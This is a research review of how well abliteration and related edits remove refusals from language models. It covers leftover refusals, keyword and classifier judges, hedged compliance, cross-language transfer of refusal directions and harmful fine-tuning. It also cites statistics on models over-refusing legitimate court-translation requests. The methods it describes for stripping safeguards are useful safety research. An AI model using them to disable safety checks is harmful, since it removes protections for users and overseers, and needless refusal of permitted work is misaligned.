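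Harmless requests are an even poorer guide to how much refusal remains, because an edited model may answer nearly all of them and still refuse many harmful ones. Before editing, Young's models refused between 4.3% and 22.3% of 350 harmless requests, some of which only sound dangerous. After editing, they refused between 0% and 7.4% of these, but still refused about a third of the harmful requests. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) reports a similar split. After abliteration, refusals of safe requests fell to zero, but the share of harmful requests that produced a harmful answer rose only from 14.5% to 55.5%.

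The results also vary from run to run, because each edit comes from a partly random search. Young ran each search once for the larger models but twice for the small Qwen pair. The refusal rate differed between the two runs in all ten combinations of model and method, by a median of 9.4 points and at most 25.2. After the optimization-based edit, the newer small model's refusal rate was 14 points higher than the older one's in the first run, but the two rates were equal in the second.

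Young used this spread to judge the single runs on the larger models. Of 16 changes between an older and a newer model, five were larger than chance variation between two runs would easily produce, assuming the spread is the same at every refusal rate. If the spread shrinks near 0% and 100%, only one change clearly stands out, a jump from 3.6% to 65.0% in the OLMo pair under one direction-based method.

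The test conditions were narrow too. Each model answered each request once, in at most 512 tokens, with its reasoning mode off and a neutral system prompt. The paired models also differ in architecture, training data and sometimes size, so the table cannot isolate the effect of newer safety training.

Young gave each search for an edit a limited budget and capped how far the edit could shift the model's responses to harmless requests. Other people had already published stripped versions of some of the same models that refused less often. One version of Qwen3.8 refused 1.4% of the harmful requests, compared with 14.0% for Young's best, and one of Olmo 3.1 refused 0.7%, compared with 10.8%. Both versions' average benchmark scores stayed within a point of the original models'. Young therefore treats the leftover refusal as "an upper bound, not a floor".

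### Keyword rules, model judges and people

All the refusal rates from Young so far come from WildGuard. Young also applied a keyword rule, which counts an answer as a refusal if it contains any of 33 marker phrases. Across all 42 edited models and 40,824 answers, the keyword rule classified 39.9% of answers as refusals and WildGuard classified 31.5%.

The 8-point gap understates the disagreement because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. The keyword rule alone flagged 7,503 answers, and WildGuard alone flagged 4,059. The labels divide as follows per 100 answers.

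| | WildGuard: refusal | WildGuard: not a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords: refusal | 21.5 | 18.4 |
| Keywords: not a refusal | 9.9 | 50.2 |

Of the roughly 50 answers that at least one method calls a refusal, both methods agree on fewer than half.

Cohen's κ (kappa) is a standard measure of agreement that allows for luck. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, gives the formula as

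κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e),

where P_o is the observed rate of agreement and P_e is the rate expected by chance. Here the two methods agree on 21.5 + 50.2 = 71.7 of 100 answers, so P_o is 0.717. If they assigned the same numbers of labels at random, both would say "refusal" with probability 0.399 × 0.315 and both would say "not a refusal" with probability 0.601 × 0.685. The sum, P_e, is 0.537. So κ is (0.717 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537), or 0.39. A value of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. On the scale in *Evaluating Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs in Multimodal Search Relevance Judgements* (2024), 0.39 is at the top of the "fair" band.

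κ has a known weakness that matters for stripped models. When nearly all answers have the same label, chance agreement is already high and a few disagreements pull κ down sharply. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* reports values slightly below zero for this reason. Young's results for eight publicly released stripped models show the same effect. On those models the keyword rule and WildGuard agree on 78.6% of answers, more than before, yet κ is only 0.18. So a low κ isn't by itself proof of a bad judge. But the counts also differ greatly: the keyword rule finds 22.9% refusals in these models and WildGuard 6.4%.

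Editing seems to make keywords less reliable for detecting refusals. On the unedited models, the keyword rule and WildGuard agreed with κ = 0.73. Keywords probably become less reliable because edited models often comply while still using cautionary language. Young found that 90.9% of the answers flagged only by keywords matched only safety words such as "illegal" or "harmful", and contained no phrase in which the model itself declined. In an extreme case, the optimization-edited Gemma 4 had a refusal rate of 22.3% by keywords and 0.6% by WildGuard.

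When the keyword search covers only the first 100 tokens of each answer, the overall refusal rate it gives falls to 32.0%, almost the same as WildGuard's 31.5%. But the two rates still differ by an average of 7 points for individual models, with the keyword rate sometimes higher and sometimes lower, so the close totals overstate how much the shorter search helps.

WildGuard agrees much better with Qwen3Guard, another classifier, at κ = 0.82 on the edited models. This agreement is evidence that they are accurate only if they don't make the same mistakes. Young had no human labels to check them against, and nobody has validated WildGuard on edited models. In an earlier benchmark that Young cites, agreement with human labels was 0.37 for keywords, 0.61 for WildGuard and about 0.81 for model judges fine-tuned for the task. WildGuard and the OLMo models also come from the same developer and have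 overlapping training data. The OLMo increase is 37 points with WildGuard and 32 with Qwen3Guard, so that result does not depend on WildGuard alone.

Safety classifiers can also overstate how much refusal remains by mislabeling compliant answers as refusals. *When Refusal Looks Safe* tested five classifiers that label refusals explicitly. On average, they correctly labeled 98.9% of refusals but only 86.1% of compliant answers. With that error rate, a model that never refused would appear to refuse about 14% of the time. WildGuard's error rate on Young's requests must be lower for at least some models, since it labeled only 0.6% of Gemma 4's responses as refusals. But classifiers are more likely to mislabel a compliant answer when it contains refusal-like phrases, which disclaimers often include.

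People find the task easier. In the study by Agnihotri and colleagues, two annotators independently labeled 200 answers and agreed on 195. The best model judge correlated almost perfectly with these labels, but the correlation compares totals for each model, not labels on individual answers, so opposite errors could cancel out and make the judge look more accurate than it is. Agnihotri and colleagues also found that models often misjudge whether their own answers are refusals.

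### Refused, not refused and harmful

Even a perfect count of refusals doesn't show how many answers were harmful. Of every 100 answers from the 32 edited models in Young's four larger pairs, WildGuard labels 32 as refusals. A classifier from the HarmBench project labels 51 of the other 68 as harmful. The remaining 17, a quarter of the 68, are not harmful by that classifier's standard.

Of every 100 answers, 32 were refusals, 51 were harmful, and 17 were neither. Readers who are given only the refusal rate may assume those 17 were harmful, while readers given only the harmful rate may assume they were refusals. The size of this middle group also depends on the judge. By WildGuard's own label for harmful answers, only 38 of the 68 answers that weren't refusals are harmful, which leaves 30 in the middle.

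A model can refuse less often than another and still give fewer harmful answers, because some responses are neither refusals nor harmful. After one direction-based edit, Gemma 4 refused 40.4% of requests and gave harmful answers to 31.6%, while Gemma 2 refused 45.2% and gave harmful answers to 45.5%. About 28% of Gemma 4's responses were in this middle group, compared with about 9% of Gemma 2's.

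Several kinds of answer could end up in the middle group:

- The model may avoid the harmful part of the request without declining.
- It may try to help and fail. *Ablating Safety* counts such "useless non-refusal" separately. In that study, as Young reports, deleting one direction raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but raised the score on security tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50.
- The request may allow a harmless answer.

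Garbled text explains little, since it made up at most 0.6% of any edited model's answers. The length limit probably isn't the main explanation either. It cut off about two-thirds of the non-refusing answers, but judging only the first 256 tokens of each answer, instead of up to 512, lowered the share of harmful answers by just 1.6 percentage points.

The middle group doesn't shrink along with refusals. By the HarmBench label, it makes up only about 4 in 100 answers from the unedited models, because they refuse most requests. It makes up 17 in 100 from Young's edited models and about 18 from the eight public releases, which refuse only 6.4% of requests. The pattern is similar by WildGuard's label, with 30 in Young's models and 31 in the public releases. Incomplete removal is a weak explanation for the middle group, because its size holds steady while refusals fall to a fifth of their level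 in Young's models. The comparison is rough, because the public releases cover only five of the ten original models, and some of the middle group may be failed attempts to help. But if these models keep a tendency to avoid harm, it may be easier to find in these answers than in the remaining refusals.

### Leftover refusals and pretraining data

Young's comparison does not explain why some models keep more refusals than others under the same kind of edit. Agnihotri and colleagues tested one possible reason, the safety content of the pretraining data. Their ten models were GLM-4, Llama 3.3, Qwen3, the standard 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2, and six versions of SmolLM2 of the same size with different pretraining data. Each model received 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests before and after abliteration, and ChatGPT-5 was the main judge.

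Of the six versions, the one with all four safety ingredients lost the fewest refusals. The version that lacked only the refusal dialogues changed little and still refused at a high rate. The standard release and the versions trained on raw or merely filtered text lost more. The version with only filtering and rewriting lost many of its refusals, even though it had refused more harmful requests than any other version before the edit. Among the ordinary chat models, GLM-4 and Llama 3.3 both lost refusals, and Llama 3.3 lost the most.

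These results give the pretraining explanation some support. The six versions are the same size and went through the same edit, so the differences between them plausibly come from their data. The version with harm labels but no added refusal dialogues is the most informative, because its remaining refusals can't be explained by extra examples of refusing in pretraining. Perhaps a model trained on text marked as harmful links harm to refusal in more than one way.

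Refusal could survive because the training data changed where the model stores it, without making the model more averse to harm. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that combined safety data spreads safety cues more widely across the model's internal representation, so a single deletion would miss some of them. Post-training can have the same effect. Young cites a defense that fine-tunes models on longer refusals. It limited the loss of refusals after abliteration to at most 10%, compared with 70–80% in ordinary models. This defense makes refusals harder to delete, but nothing suggests that it gives the model better values.

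The sample is also small, with only 50 harmful requests. If a model refuses 40 of them, its observed refusal rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 89%. Agnihotri and colleagues give no error bars, and they tested only one trained model per data recipe. Their judge counted redirection to general safety advice as refusal, so the totals may include some soft refusals, which avoid the harmful content without declining.

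The clearest reason for caution about this experiment is that the edit removed none of Qwen3's refusals, even though Zhao and Dong's versions of Qwen3 refuse almost nothing. Since the edit failed completely on Qwen3, it may also have failed partly on some SmolLM2 versions. Varying the pretraining data while keeping the edit fixed is a good design, but the experiment needs a second kind of edit to show that the surviving refusals don't just reflect a poor match between the edit and the model.

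### When a leftover refusal shows a disposition

If an edited model still refuses 30% of harmful requests, the edit may have been incomplete, or the model may have a remaining disposition against harm. If the edit was incomplete, a different edit should remove most of those refusals, and the refused requests may differ between repeat runs. Refusals that come from a remaining disposition should survive different kinds of edit, fall on much the same requests each time, and be more common for more serious harms.

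Most of Young's evidence points to incomplete edits. At least one edited version each of Gemma 4, Olmo 3.1 and Qwen3.8 refused between 0.6% and 1.4% of the 972 requests (about 6 to 14), and judge errors could account for some of those. The refused requests also varied when Young repeated the same method on the same small Qwen model, with agreement between the two runs ranging from κ = 0.08, barely above chance, to 0.79. Low refusal rates can depress κ, as explained above, but a stable objection to particular harms should still give more consistent results.

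Nobody has properly tested the prediction that edited models' remaining refusals track serious harm. Fifteen of the 32 edited models in the larger pairs refused none of the 200 malicious-code requests. That would be surprising if the prediction were right, but Young did not rate the requests by severity.

The original models may still have had a disposition behind their refusals. A stronger edit might stop refusals by destroying that disposition, much as Reblitz-Richardson's edit of Llama 3.1 8B damaged its moral judgment. The public releases' benchmark scores barely changed, which rules out broad damage, but those benchmarks cover knowledge, mathematics, coding and following instructions, not moral judgment. To find out whether the edit removed a disposition, a researcher would also have to test moral judgment before and after it.

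Refusals that survive every edit are also ambiguous evidence of a disposition, because a model can store a habit of refusing in many places. The evidence would be stronger if these refusals also became more common as the harm became more serious, with the topic and wording held fixed. The seven SmolLM2 models would be good for testing this, since their remaining refusals already seem to depend on their pretraining data.

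## Warnings, hedges and evasive answers in place of refusal

A model whose refusals have been removed can still warn, lecture, stay vague or change the subject. Some answers from Young's edited models were neither refusals nor harmful, and many that complied contained cautionary words. Some responses like these withhold the harmful content and others provide it, but audits of these models often give both the same label.

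### Answers that accompany the content and answers that withhold it

Suppose a model treated coffee as dangerous, and a user asked how to brew a strong cup. The model could respond in any of these ways without refusing.

| Form | Example | Requested content |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | Warns that caffeine disrupts sleep, before or after complete instructions | Supplied |
| Moral comment | Gives complete instructions and adds that relying on coffee shows poor discipline | Supplied |
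| Vague answer | Recommends good beans and hot water, with no amounts or times | Mostly withheld |
| Reinterpretation | Takes "a strong cup" to mean a mug that is hard to break | Withheld |
| Arguing the opposite | Makes the case for weak coffee | Withheld |
| Safety lecture | Describes the effects of too much caffeine and stops | Withheld |

When a model answers a harmful request but adds a disclaimer or moral comment, the response is hedged compliance. Reinterpreting the request, arguing the opposite or lecturing instead of answering is a soft refusal. Vague answers are harder to classify, because a model may leave out details such as amounts either to avoid harm or because it doesn't know them.

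Researchers define refusal differently. The judge in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) classifies answers by content, so a warning without the harmful content is a refusal, and concern followed by the content is compliance. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) classifies them by wording. An answer is a refusal if the assistant says anywhere in it that it can't or won't help, even if the content follows, while warnings and silent changes of subject never count. The caffeine lecture is therefore a refusal only under the first rule, and "I can't help with that, but here is the method" is a refusal only under the second.

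Labels for answers between refusal and compliance can be just as ambiguous. *Steering the CensorShip* (2025) treats phrases such as "Please note that" as markers of partial refusal, though they could easily introduce a complete answer. In an audit of abliterated models, the security company Alice (2026) defines a partial answer as one with some harmful content and "significant hedging or omissions". An answer can meet this definition by hedging without leaving anything out, so a count of partial answers can't show how much the models withheld.

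### Hedged compliance in ordinary models

Tech Against Terrorism graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models to requests for help with terrorism. Its director, Adam Hadley, reported the pilot in CTC Sentinel (2026). The models refused fully in 57% of cases. Hedged compliance was the most common kind of answer other than refusal, at 15%.

Two of the 27 models were open models whose refusals third parties had removed. They complied with 89% and 100% of requests, but Hadley does not report how many of those answers were hedged. If every model gave the same number of answers, these two models' compliant answers made up (0.89 + 1.00) / 27, or 7%, of the total. Even if all of them were hedged, at least 8 of the 15 percentage points, more than half, came from models that still had their refusals.

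The pilot has other limits. Hadley defines hedged compliance as an answer that opens with a refusal and then supplies everything, but describes the 15% as answers that open with a warning. Each model answered each prompt only once, and the prompts covered 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse on the organization's list. Compliance rose from 17% to 42% when the same request came with a stated research purpose instead of a harmful one.

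Since ordinary models hedge this often, a model whose refusals have been removed may have kept its disclaimers from the original. To find out what the removal changed, researchers have to compare the same model before and after it.

### Disclaimers before and after abliteration

The most careful comparison of this kind uses legitimate requests. Staff at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court use language models to translate and summarize rulings, some of which describe violent and sexual offenses in detail. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* turned 100 of the most severe passages into 5,200 prompts and gave each prompt to Llama 3.3 70B three times. Three model judges then voted on whether each answer was a refusal and whether it added a warning about the content.

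Abliteration reduced refusals from 6.8% to zero but disclaimers only from 7.9% to 5.1%. The starting figure for disclaimers is uncertain, because the rates for summaries (3.7%) and translations (9.4%) average about 6.6%, not 7.9%. Depending on which figure is right, 65% to 78% of the disclaimers remained.

The edit may have suppressed disclaimers more than these totals suggest. A model can add a disclaimer only to a task it carries out, and the edited model carried out tasks that the original had refused. If those tasks involved the most disturbing passages, the edited model probably added disclaimers there, which would partly offset the drop on other tasks.

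Withholding fell much further. One judge found that the original model softened or left out sensitive details in 12.3% of its summaries, compared with 3.7% for the abliterated model. This measure is less reliable than the disclaimer count because it comes from a single judge, the judges agreed only moderately about softening, and the two models wrote summaries of different lengths. But the researchers also read some of the summaries and found that the original model sometimes omitted crucial details of an offense that the abliterated model kept.

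Refusals and disclaimers also vary separately in unedited models. On the same court texts, gpt-oss-20b refused 14.7% of summaries and 7.0% of translations but never added a disclaimer. Gemma 4 31B almost never refused but added disclaimers to 26.5% of its translations. A system prompt that explicitly permitted sensitive material and asked for no warnings mainly suppressed Llama's disclaimers and had only a moderate effect on its refusals. If the two behaviors are this separable, deleting a refusal direction could easily leave disclaimers in place.

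These disclaimers comment on a disturbing text rather than object to helping with something wrong, so the result may not carry over to harmful requests. Abliteration can also remove expressions of concern. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) studied replies to people who mention suicidal thoughts. Deleting the refusal direction made models less likely to acknowledge those thoughts explicitly in all six combinations of model and dataset, and in five of the six it increased the share of replies that a risk rubric flagged. Acknowledging the danger is a large part of a good answer in that setting, so the lost acknowledgments were more useful than stock warnings.

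### Strict and broad counts of the same answers

Failure-First, a project that studies attacks on language models and on the robots they control, reports that hedging grew with model size in four abliterated Qwen3.5 models tested on a collection of jailbreak prompts. A language model labeled each answer as a refusal, full compliance or partial compliance. An answer counted as partial compliance if it hedged but still contained harmful content.

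| Model size (billions of parameters) | Full | Partial | Refusal | Strict compliance rate | Broad compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 486 | 1 | 0 | 99.8% | 100% |
| 1.9 | 615 | 0 | 34 | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| 4.2 | 789 | 138 | 81 | 78.3% | 92.0% |
| 9.0 | 1,095 | 924 | 0 | 54.2% | 100% |

The strict rate counts only full compliance, and the broad rate adds partial compliance. Of the largest model's 2,019 answers, 1,095 complied fully and 924 complied partially, so its strict rate is 54.2% and its broad rate is 100%. The model refused nothing, and by the project's own definition every answer contained harmful content, but someone who saw only the strict rate could conclude that it had kept nearly half of its safety.

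The trend with size is poor evidence that hedging survives abliteration, because the project's figures for unmodified Qwen3.5 models are similar. The unmodified 9B model also refused nothing, and 42.6% of its answers (1,144 of 2,683) were partial, compared with 45.8% after abliteration. If both figures are right, the edit hardly changed how often this model hedged.

The figures for the unmodified models may be wrong, because they probably include some answers from the stripped models, whose refusals were removed. The unmodified and stripped 2B models have identical results, with 615 full compliances, no partial answers and 34 refusals each. At the next size up, the two versions have the same numbers of partial answers and refusals. Only the smallest size shows a clear difference, and there the hedging almost disappeared. The unmodified model gave 388 partial answers out of 1,882, while the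 stripped one gave a single partial answer out of 487.

The project's pages also give inconsistent figures. Another Failure-First page lists a strict rate of 47.3% for the stripped 9B model, not 54.2%. A third page puts the partial share at 76.2% for larger abliterated models, 40.9% for Qwen models and only 6.2% outside these two groups, so the hedging could be as much a trait of the Qwen family as an effect of size. The number of prompts per model varied about fourfold, and the project acknowledges that a different mix of prompts could explain part of the trend.

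It is hard to know who is responsible for the project's numbers. Its annual report, *The State of Adversarial AI Safety 2026* (Wedd, 2026), has a named author, but the project credits the underlying reports to Martha Jones and Rose Tyler, who are characters in *Doctor Who*.

### Case reports of deflection

People who make or test models whose refusals have been removed sometimes publish their own results. These reports are closer to case reports than to studies, but they include examples of models that withhold content without refusing.

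In *Qwen3.5-9B-abliterated*, the developer darkengross describes an edited version of the 9B model that Failure-First tested. After abliteration alone, the model gave harmful content for only 13 of 150 harmful prompts (8.7%). According to the developer, it had stopped saying "I cannot" but still deflected. Further training on compliant answers raised the rate to 99.3%.

Failure-First found harmful content in every answer from a Qwen3.5 9B with its refusals removed, while darkengross found it in fewer than a tenth. The two used different edits, prompts and judges, so neither figure can be treated as a fixed property of the model. Failure-First used jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get compliance, and darkengross relied on a very small safety classifier, which may have missed some harmful answers. If darkengross's figure is roughly right, an edit can remove nearly all the wording of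 refusal from a model that still withholds most harmful content. Counting refusal keywords would then make the edit look almost completely successful.

Abliterlitics' *Gemma 4 12B Unified* compares 12 modified versions of one Gemma model on 400 harmful requests. Its judge counts a response as a refusal if it deflects or gives an overview without the requested content. By that standard, the original model complied with 21.0% of requests, and the ten abliterated versions with 45.8% to 89.8%. Even the most compliant abliterated version failed to supply the requested content for 41 requests.

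Much of what this judge counts as refusal may have nothing to do with avoiding harm. One abliterated version complied with every chemical and biological request but with only 32% of the requests for copyrighted text, compared with 56% for the original. Of the 95 responses counted as refusals, 68 were in the copyright category. An edit that removes refusals is unlikely to make a model more protective of copyrighted text. More likely, the model couldn't recall the text, since the judge also counts failed attempts at recall as refusals. Auditors of withheld content need to check whether the model could have supplied it.

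### How a refusal can turn into a warning

Some soft refusals may be ordinary refusals that have lost their usual wording. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) switched off internal features associated with harmful requests in a late layer of Gemma 2 9B. Some of the model's answers then changed from "I cannot provide instructions" to third-person warnings such as "This is a dangerous request". These warnings contain no explicit refusal, but the user may still not get what they asked for.

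Questions about the model's own instructions, such as what its system prompt says, produced a similar change. Before the intervention, a model judge labeled 65% of the answers as formal refusals and 35% as deflections. Switching off the features associated with such questions changed the judge's labels to 40% formal refusals, 50% deflections and 10% neither. Refusals fell much further according to a phrase-based classifier, from 100% to 35%, though the model disclosed little more than before.

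These tests used only 10 to 20 prompts of each kind, so the percentages are rough. But they show one way incomplete removal could produce safety lectures and evasive answers.

Khindkar and Povarova also changed the wording without removing the refusal. They steered the model along a direction that separates harmful from ordinary requests when it was asked about its own instructions. The model still refused more than 80% of the time, but words about safety and harm rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. With random directions of the same size, the rate was between 1.13 and 2.16. The increase may mean that this language is a matter of style, which researchers can adjust independently of the decision to refuse. But the added direction came from harmful requests, so the language may also reflect the model mistaking a harmless question for a harmful one.

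### Hedging when there is nothing to refuse

A stripped model that hedges less than the original may seem less concerned about harm. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) tested whether abliteration also changes hedging in a task that no model refuses. A Gemma 4 model, a Qwen3 model and an abliterated version of each played the research director of an investment fund. Every week for 18 weeks, the four models predicted whether each of 60 Warsaw stocks would rise or fall, making five attempts at each prediction. They made 21,600 decisions in total and refused none.

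Each answer included a confidence score from 0 to 1 and a one-sentence "confession" giving the case against the model's decision. In these confessions, Fafuła counted words of uncertainty, such as "risk" and "doubt", and words of concession, such as "although" and "despite". Every model received the same evidence, so differences between an original model and its edited version should come from the edit.

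| Measure | Gemma 4 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the share of predicted rises | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Uncertainty words per 100 words | 3.68 → 2.73 | 3.46 → 1.29 |
| Concessive words per 100 words | 0.79 → 2.18 | 1.29 → 2.28 |
| Both kinds together | 4.47 → 4.90 | 4.74 → 3.57 |
| Change in mean confidence | −0.008 | +0.109 |

After the edit, Gemma and Qwen both became more optimistic, used fewer words of uncertainty and made more concessions. Qwen's stated confidence rose, while Gemma's fell very slightly. Whether hedging rose or fell overall depends on which words are counted. When words of uncertainty and concession are counted together, Gemma hedged more after the edit and Qwen hedged less.

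Each of the four models gave the same answer on every repeated attempt for 91–95% of predictions. The edited Gemma reported slightly less confidence than the original but was no more likely to change its answer, so the doubt a model expresses can change without visibly affecting how decisively it acts.

The optimism result is the most reliable because Fafuła predicted it in advance. The word list was compiled after the experiment, and a prediction about very low confidence scores failed because almost none of the models gave such scores. All the edits came from one publisher, and the task used one role and one language, Polish. The experiment also measured doubt about a share price rather than warnings about harm. Still, it shows that abliteration can change how much a model hedges when there are no refusals to remove, so a drop in cautionary language after an edit may only be a side effect.

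Fafuła also had to discard a full run because the publisher of the stripped Gemma had included an outdated template, which garbled the system prompt. Anyone who downloads stripped models and compares them with the originals could have the same problem without noticing.

### Concern or habit

If a model still adds disclaimers after its refusals are removed, it could be because it still detects harm and this influences what it writes. The disclaimers could also be a habit of style, learned because careful-sounding text often contains such phrases. Makers of models with refusals removed tend to take the second view. HauhauCS advertises no refusals in 465 requests for *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B-Uncensored-HauhauCS-Aggressive* but says that the model may occasionally add short disclaimers, which it describes as "baked into" the base model's training. Failure-First likewise treats the hedging in its largest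 model as a learned feature of high-quality text.

If disclaimers express concern, they should become more common as the content gets worse. The court study provides some evidence that they do. Refusals and disclaimers were concentrated among the 100 or so most severe of its 648 passages and were rare among the rest. But this result comes from unmodified models and combines disclaimers with refusals. The same pattern could also appear if disclaimers were a habit triggered by violent or sexual words.

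Disclaimers also vary with things that have no bearing on harm, as we would expect if they are a habit. Gemma 4 added disclaimers to 41.2% of its translations into English but only 20.2% of those into Italian, although the passages described the same offenses. Llama mostly stopped adding disclaimers when instructed to in a system prompt.

The two readings differ most in what they predict for the rest of the answer, which concern should make less complete or less usable and a habit of style should leave unchanged. None of these audits separates the disclaimer from the content well enough to show which reading is right. In the court study, the edited Llama kept most of its disclaimers but softened far fewer summaries, which fits a habit better. However, the study reports both results only for the whole set of answers, so it is unclear whether the summaries with disclaimers were the softened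 ones.

Models respond inconsistently to the same prompt, which makes a direct test possible. In the court study, prompts that produced any refusals or disclaimers usually did so in only one or two of three attempts. A researcher could give a model whose refusals have been removed the same harmful request many times, delete any disclaimers from its answers, and ask judges who don't know which answers were edited to rate how complete each one is. If the answers that originally had disclaimers were rated less complete, that would be good evidence of concern.

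For now, habit explains most short disclaimers better than residual harmlessness does, because they vary with language and instructions and often come with the full content. Deflections and softened answers are stronger candidates for residual harmlessness, since they give the user less, but an experimenter would have to rule out an incomplete edit and a lack of knowledge. Even a habitual warning might discourage some users, but these audits graded only the models' answers, not how people responded to them.

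## Other languages, longer conversations and tool use

Most tests of stripped models use a single request in English and score the text of the answer, so they would miss any refusals that remain in other languages, later in a conversation, or when the model has to act, such as by sending a fraudulent email instead of drafting one. The evidence mostly suggests that removing refusals in one language also removes them in others, although the result depends on which language the removal starts from. Weaker evidence suggests that the removal also carries over to tool use. There is hardly any evidence on longer conversations.

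### Deleting a refusal direction taken from one language

Researchers usually take a refusal direction from requests in English. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, tested whether this direction also controls refusals in other languages. They translated requests into 13 languages, including Thai, Arabic and Yoruba, and gave the models 572 harmful requests in each. They translated the answers back into English, and WildGuard, the classifier that Young used, labeled each one as refusal or compliance.

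Deleting the English direction raised compliance substantially in every language and every model. The researchers then extracted the direction from German, Chinese or Thai and deleted it in three models. Whichever language it came from, compliance reached roughly 90% or more in all the languages in which the models had originally refused reliably. This suggests that the models don't have a separate refusal mechanism for each language. The directions for different languages are nearly parallel, so deleting one removes most of the others too.

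Wang and colleagues also found that activations for harmful and harmless requests formed more distinct groups in English than in the other four languages they compared. On Llama 3.1 8B, a clustering score, which is higher when the groups are more distinct, was 0.50 for English and 0.22 for German. They measured this at the layer where they extracted the refusal direction, so the score may partly reflect refusal and not just recognition of harm. But if models recognize harm less clearly outside English, any remaining harmless behavior that depends on recognizing harm should be weaker there.

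Yoruba was the exception because the models complied with most harmful requests in it even before any edit. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 82.9% in Yoruba, compared with 1.9% in English. Gemma 2 9B complied with about 57% in Yoruba, and deleting the English direction raised that to 87%. Adding the English direction, which should make a model refuse more, cut Gemma's compliance to zero in most languages but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

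### How much refusal there was to remove

Yoruba was also the only language in that set with very little text and software for training models. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) therefore repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5 14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The unedited model complied with 24.7% of harmful requests in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik, compared with 4.9% in English.

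With starting points this different, the raw rise in compliance is misleading. Tajik compliance can rise by at most 8 points, while English compliance can rise by 95. Ivanova therefore divides the rise by the room there was for it:

normalized effect = (after − before) / (1 − before)

In Belarusian, deleting the English direction raised compliance from 0.24 to 0.99, which closed about 99% of the gap between the original rate and full compliance ((0.99 − 0.24) / (1 − 0.24)). The same calculation works with counts of refusals, which show that there were few to remove in the other two languages.

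| Language of the requests | Refusals before, out of 572 | Refusals after deleting the English direction | Share of refusals removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 544 | 1 | over 99% |
| Belarusian | 431 | 1 | over 99% |
| Bashkir | 69 | 13 | 81% |
| Tajik | 46 | 5 | 89% |

The unedited model refused only 46 of the Tajik requests. Even an edit that failed completely would have left a refusal rate of 8%, so Tajik could not have provided much evidence of refusals returning. The normalized effect is also noisier in Tajik, where a single answer changes it by about 2 percentage points, compared with about 0.2 in Belarusian.

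Removal worked much less well when the refusal direction came from Bashkir. After Ivanova deleted that direction, the model still refused 94% of the harmful requests in English, and refusals in Bashkir rose from 69 to about 159. Someone who worked only in Bashkir would see the model comply with most requests, then switch to English and find nearly all the refusals still in place because the edit never removed them. A direction captures little of what refusal depends on unless it comes from a language in which the model often refuses.

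Ivanova slightly overstates the results in concluding that directions from languages with very weak refusals don't work reliably on any language. Deleting the direction from Tajik, one such language, raised compliance in Belarusian from 25% to 72%, which removed about 63% of the refusals. The results also come from one model and rely on machine translations. Ivanova checked these using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, which helps least with Bashkir.

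### Harmful fine-tuning in one language

The effects of harmful fine-tuning also spread across languages, although unlike abliteration, it doesn't target a direction that the languages share. In *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks*, Poppi, Yong and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 7B on a small set of harmful examples in one language and tested them in nine, including Hindi, Bengali and Tagalog. Harmful answers became much more common in all nine.

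Poppi and colleagues counted an answer as harmful only if two automatic judges both labeled it harmful, and the models kept their ability to answer ordinary test questions in several languages. The rise in harmful answers therefore probably reflects real compliance, not garbled output. They also found that copying the most important fifth of the weights from the fine-tuned model into the original was enough to undo its safety training in every language, so the languages seem to rely on many of the same weights. But they measured the share of harmful answers, which doesn't show how many of the remaining answers were refusals.

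Later training might change how often a stripped model refuses. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (a 2026 study of Llama 3.2, Qwen3 and Gemma 3) used harmless data in nine languages to fine-tune models whose refusals had not been removed. The effect on safety depended on both the training language and the test language. In some combinations compliance with adversarial requests rose fourfold, and training in a language other than English often made models comply or refuse too readily. Anyone building a model organism trains a stripped model further, and if harmless data can make an ordinary model refuse more, it might do the same to a stripped one. It would be sensible to count refusals again after the last round of training, in the language of the experiment.

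### When poor language skills look like safety

A model whose refusals have been removed may give fewer harmful answers in Hindi than in English because it is bad at Hindi, rather than because it has started refusing again. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, measured how often this happens in ten unmodified models. Each harmful request came with the address of a web page that directly supported the harmful goal. The model first decided whether to fetch the page and then wrote an answer.

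In one experiment the request stayed in English, but the page was in another language and the model had to answer in that language. An automatic judge labeled the answers as harmful or not, and a second automatic audit then sorted a sample of the non-harmful answers by what had happened. These results are for the four smallest models, which have 3 to 14 billion parameters.

| What the answer really was | Chinese | Hindi | Swahili | Igbo |
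|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real refusal | 50.5% | 30.5% | 25.0% | 8.9% |
| Declined because of the language | 8.4% | 25.7% | 16.9% | 19.3% |
| No usable answer | 28.4% | 39.0% | 54.7% | 69.6% |
| Harmful after all | 12.6% | 4.8% | 3.5% | 2.2% |

For Chinese and Hindi together, only 40.0% of the 200 audited answers were real refusals. Another 51.5% either cited the language as the problem or gave nothing usable. The 51.5% falls to 34.5% if generic answers don't count as failures, since they may be deliberate evasion, like some of the answers described earlier. The audit's categories weren't checked against human labels, so the exact shares are uncertain. In the six larger models, refusal was the most common category in all four languages, at 70% to 91%. The problem therefore mainly affects small models, but many of the stripped models that researchers study are about that size.

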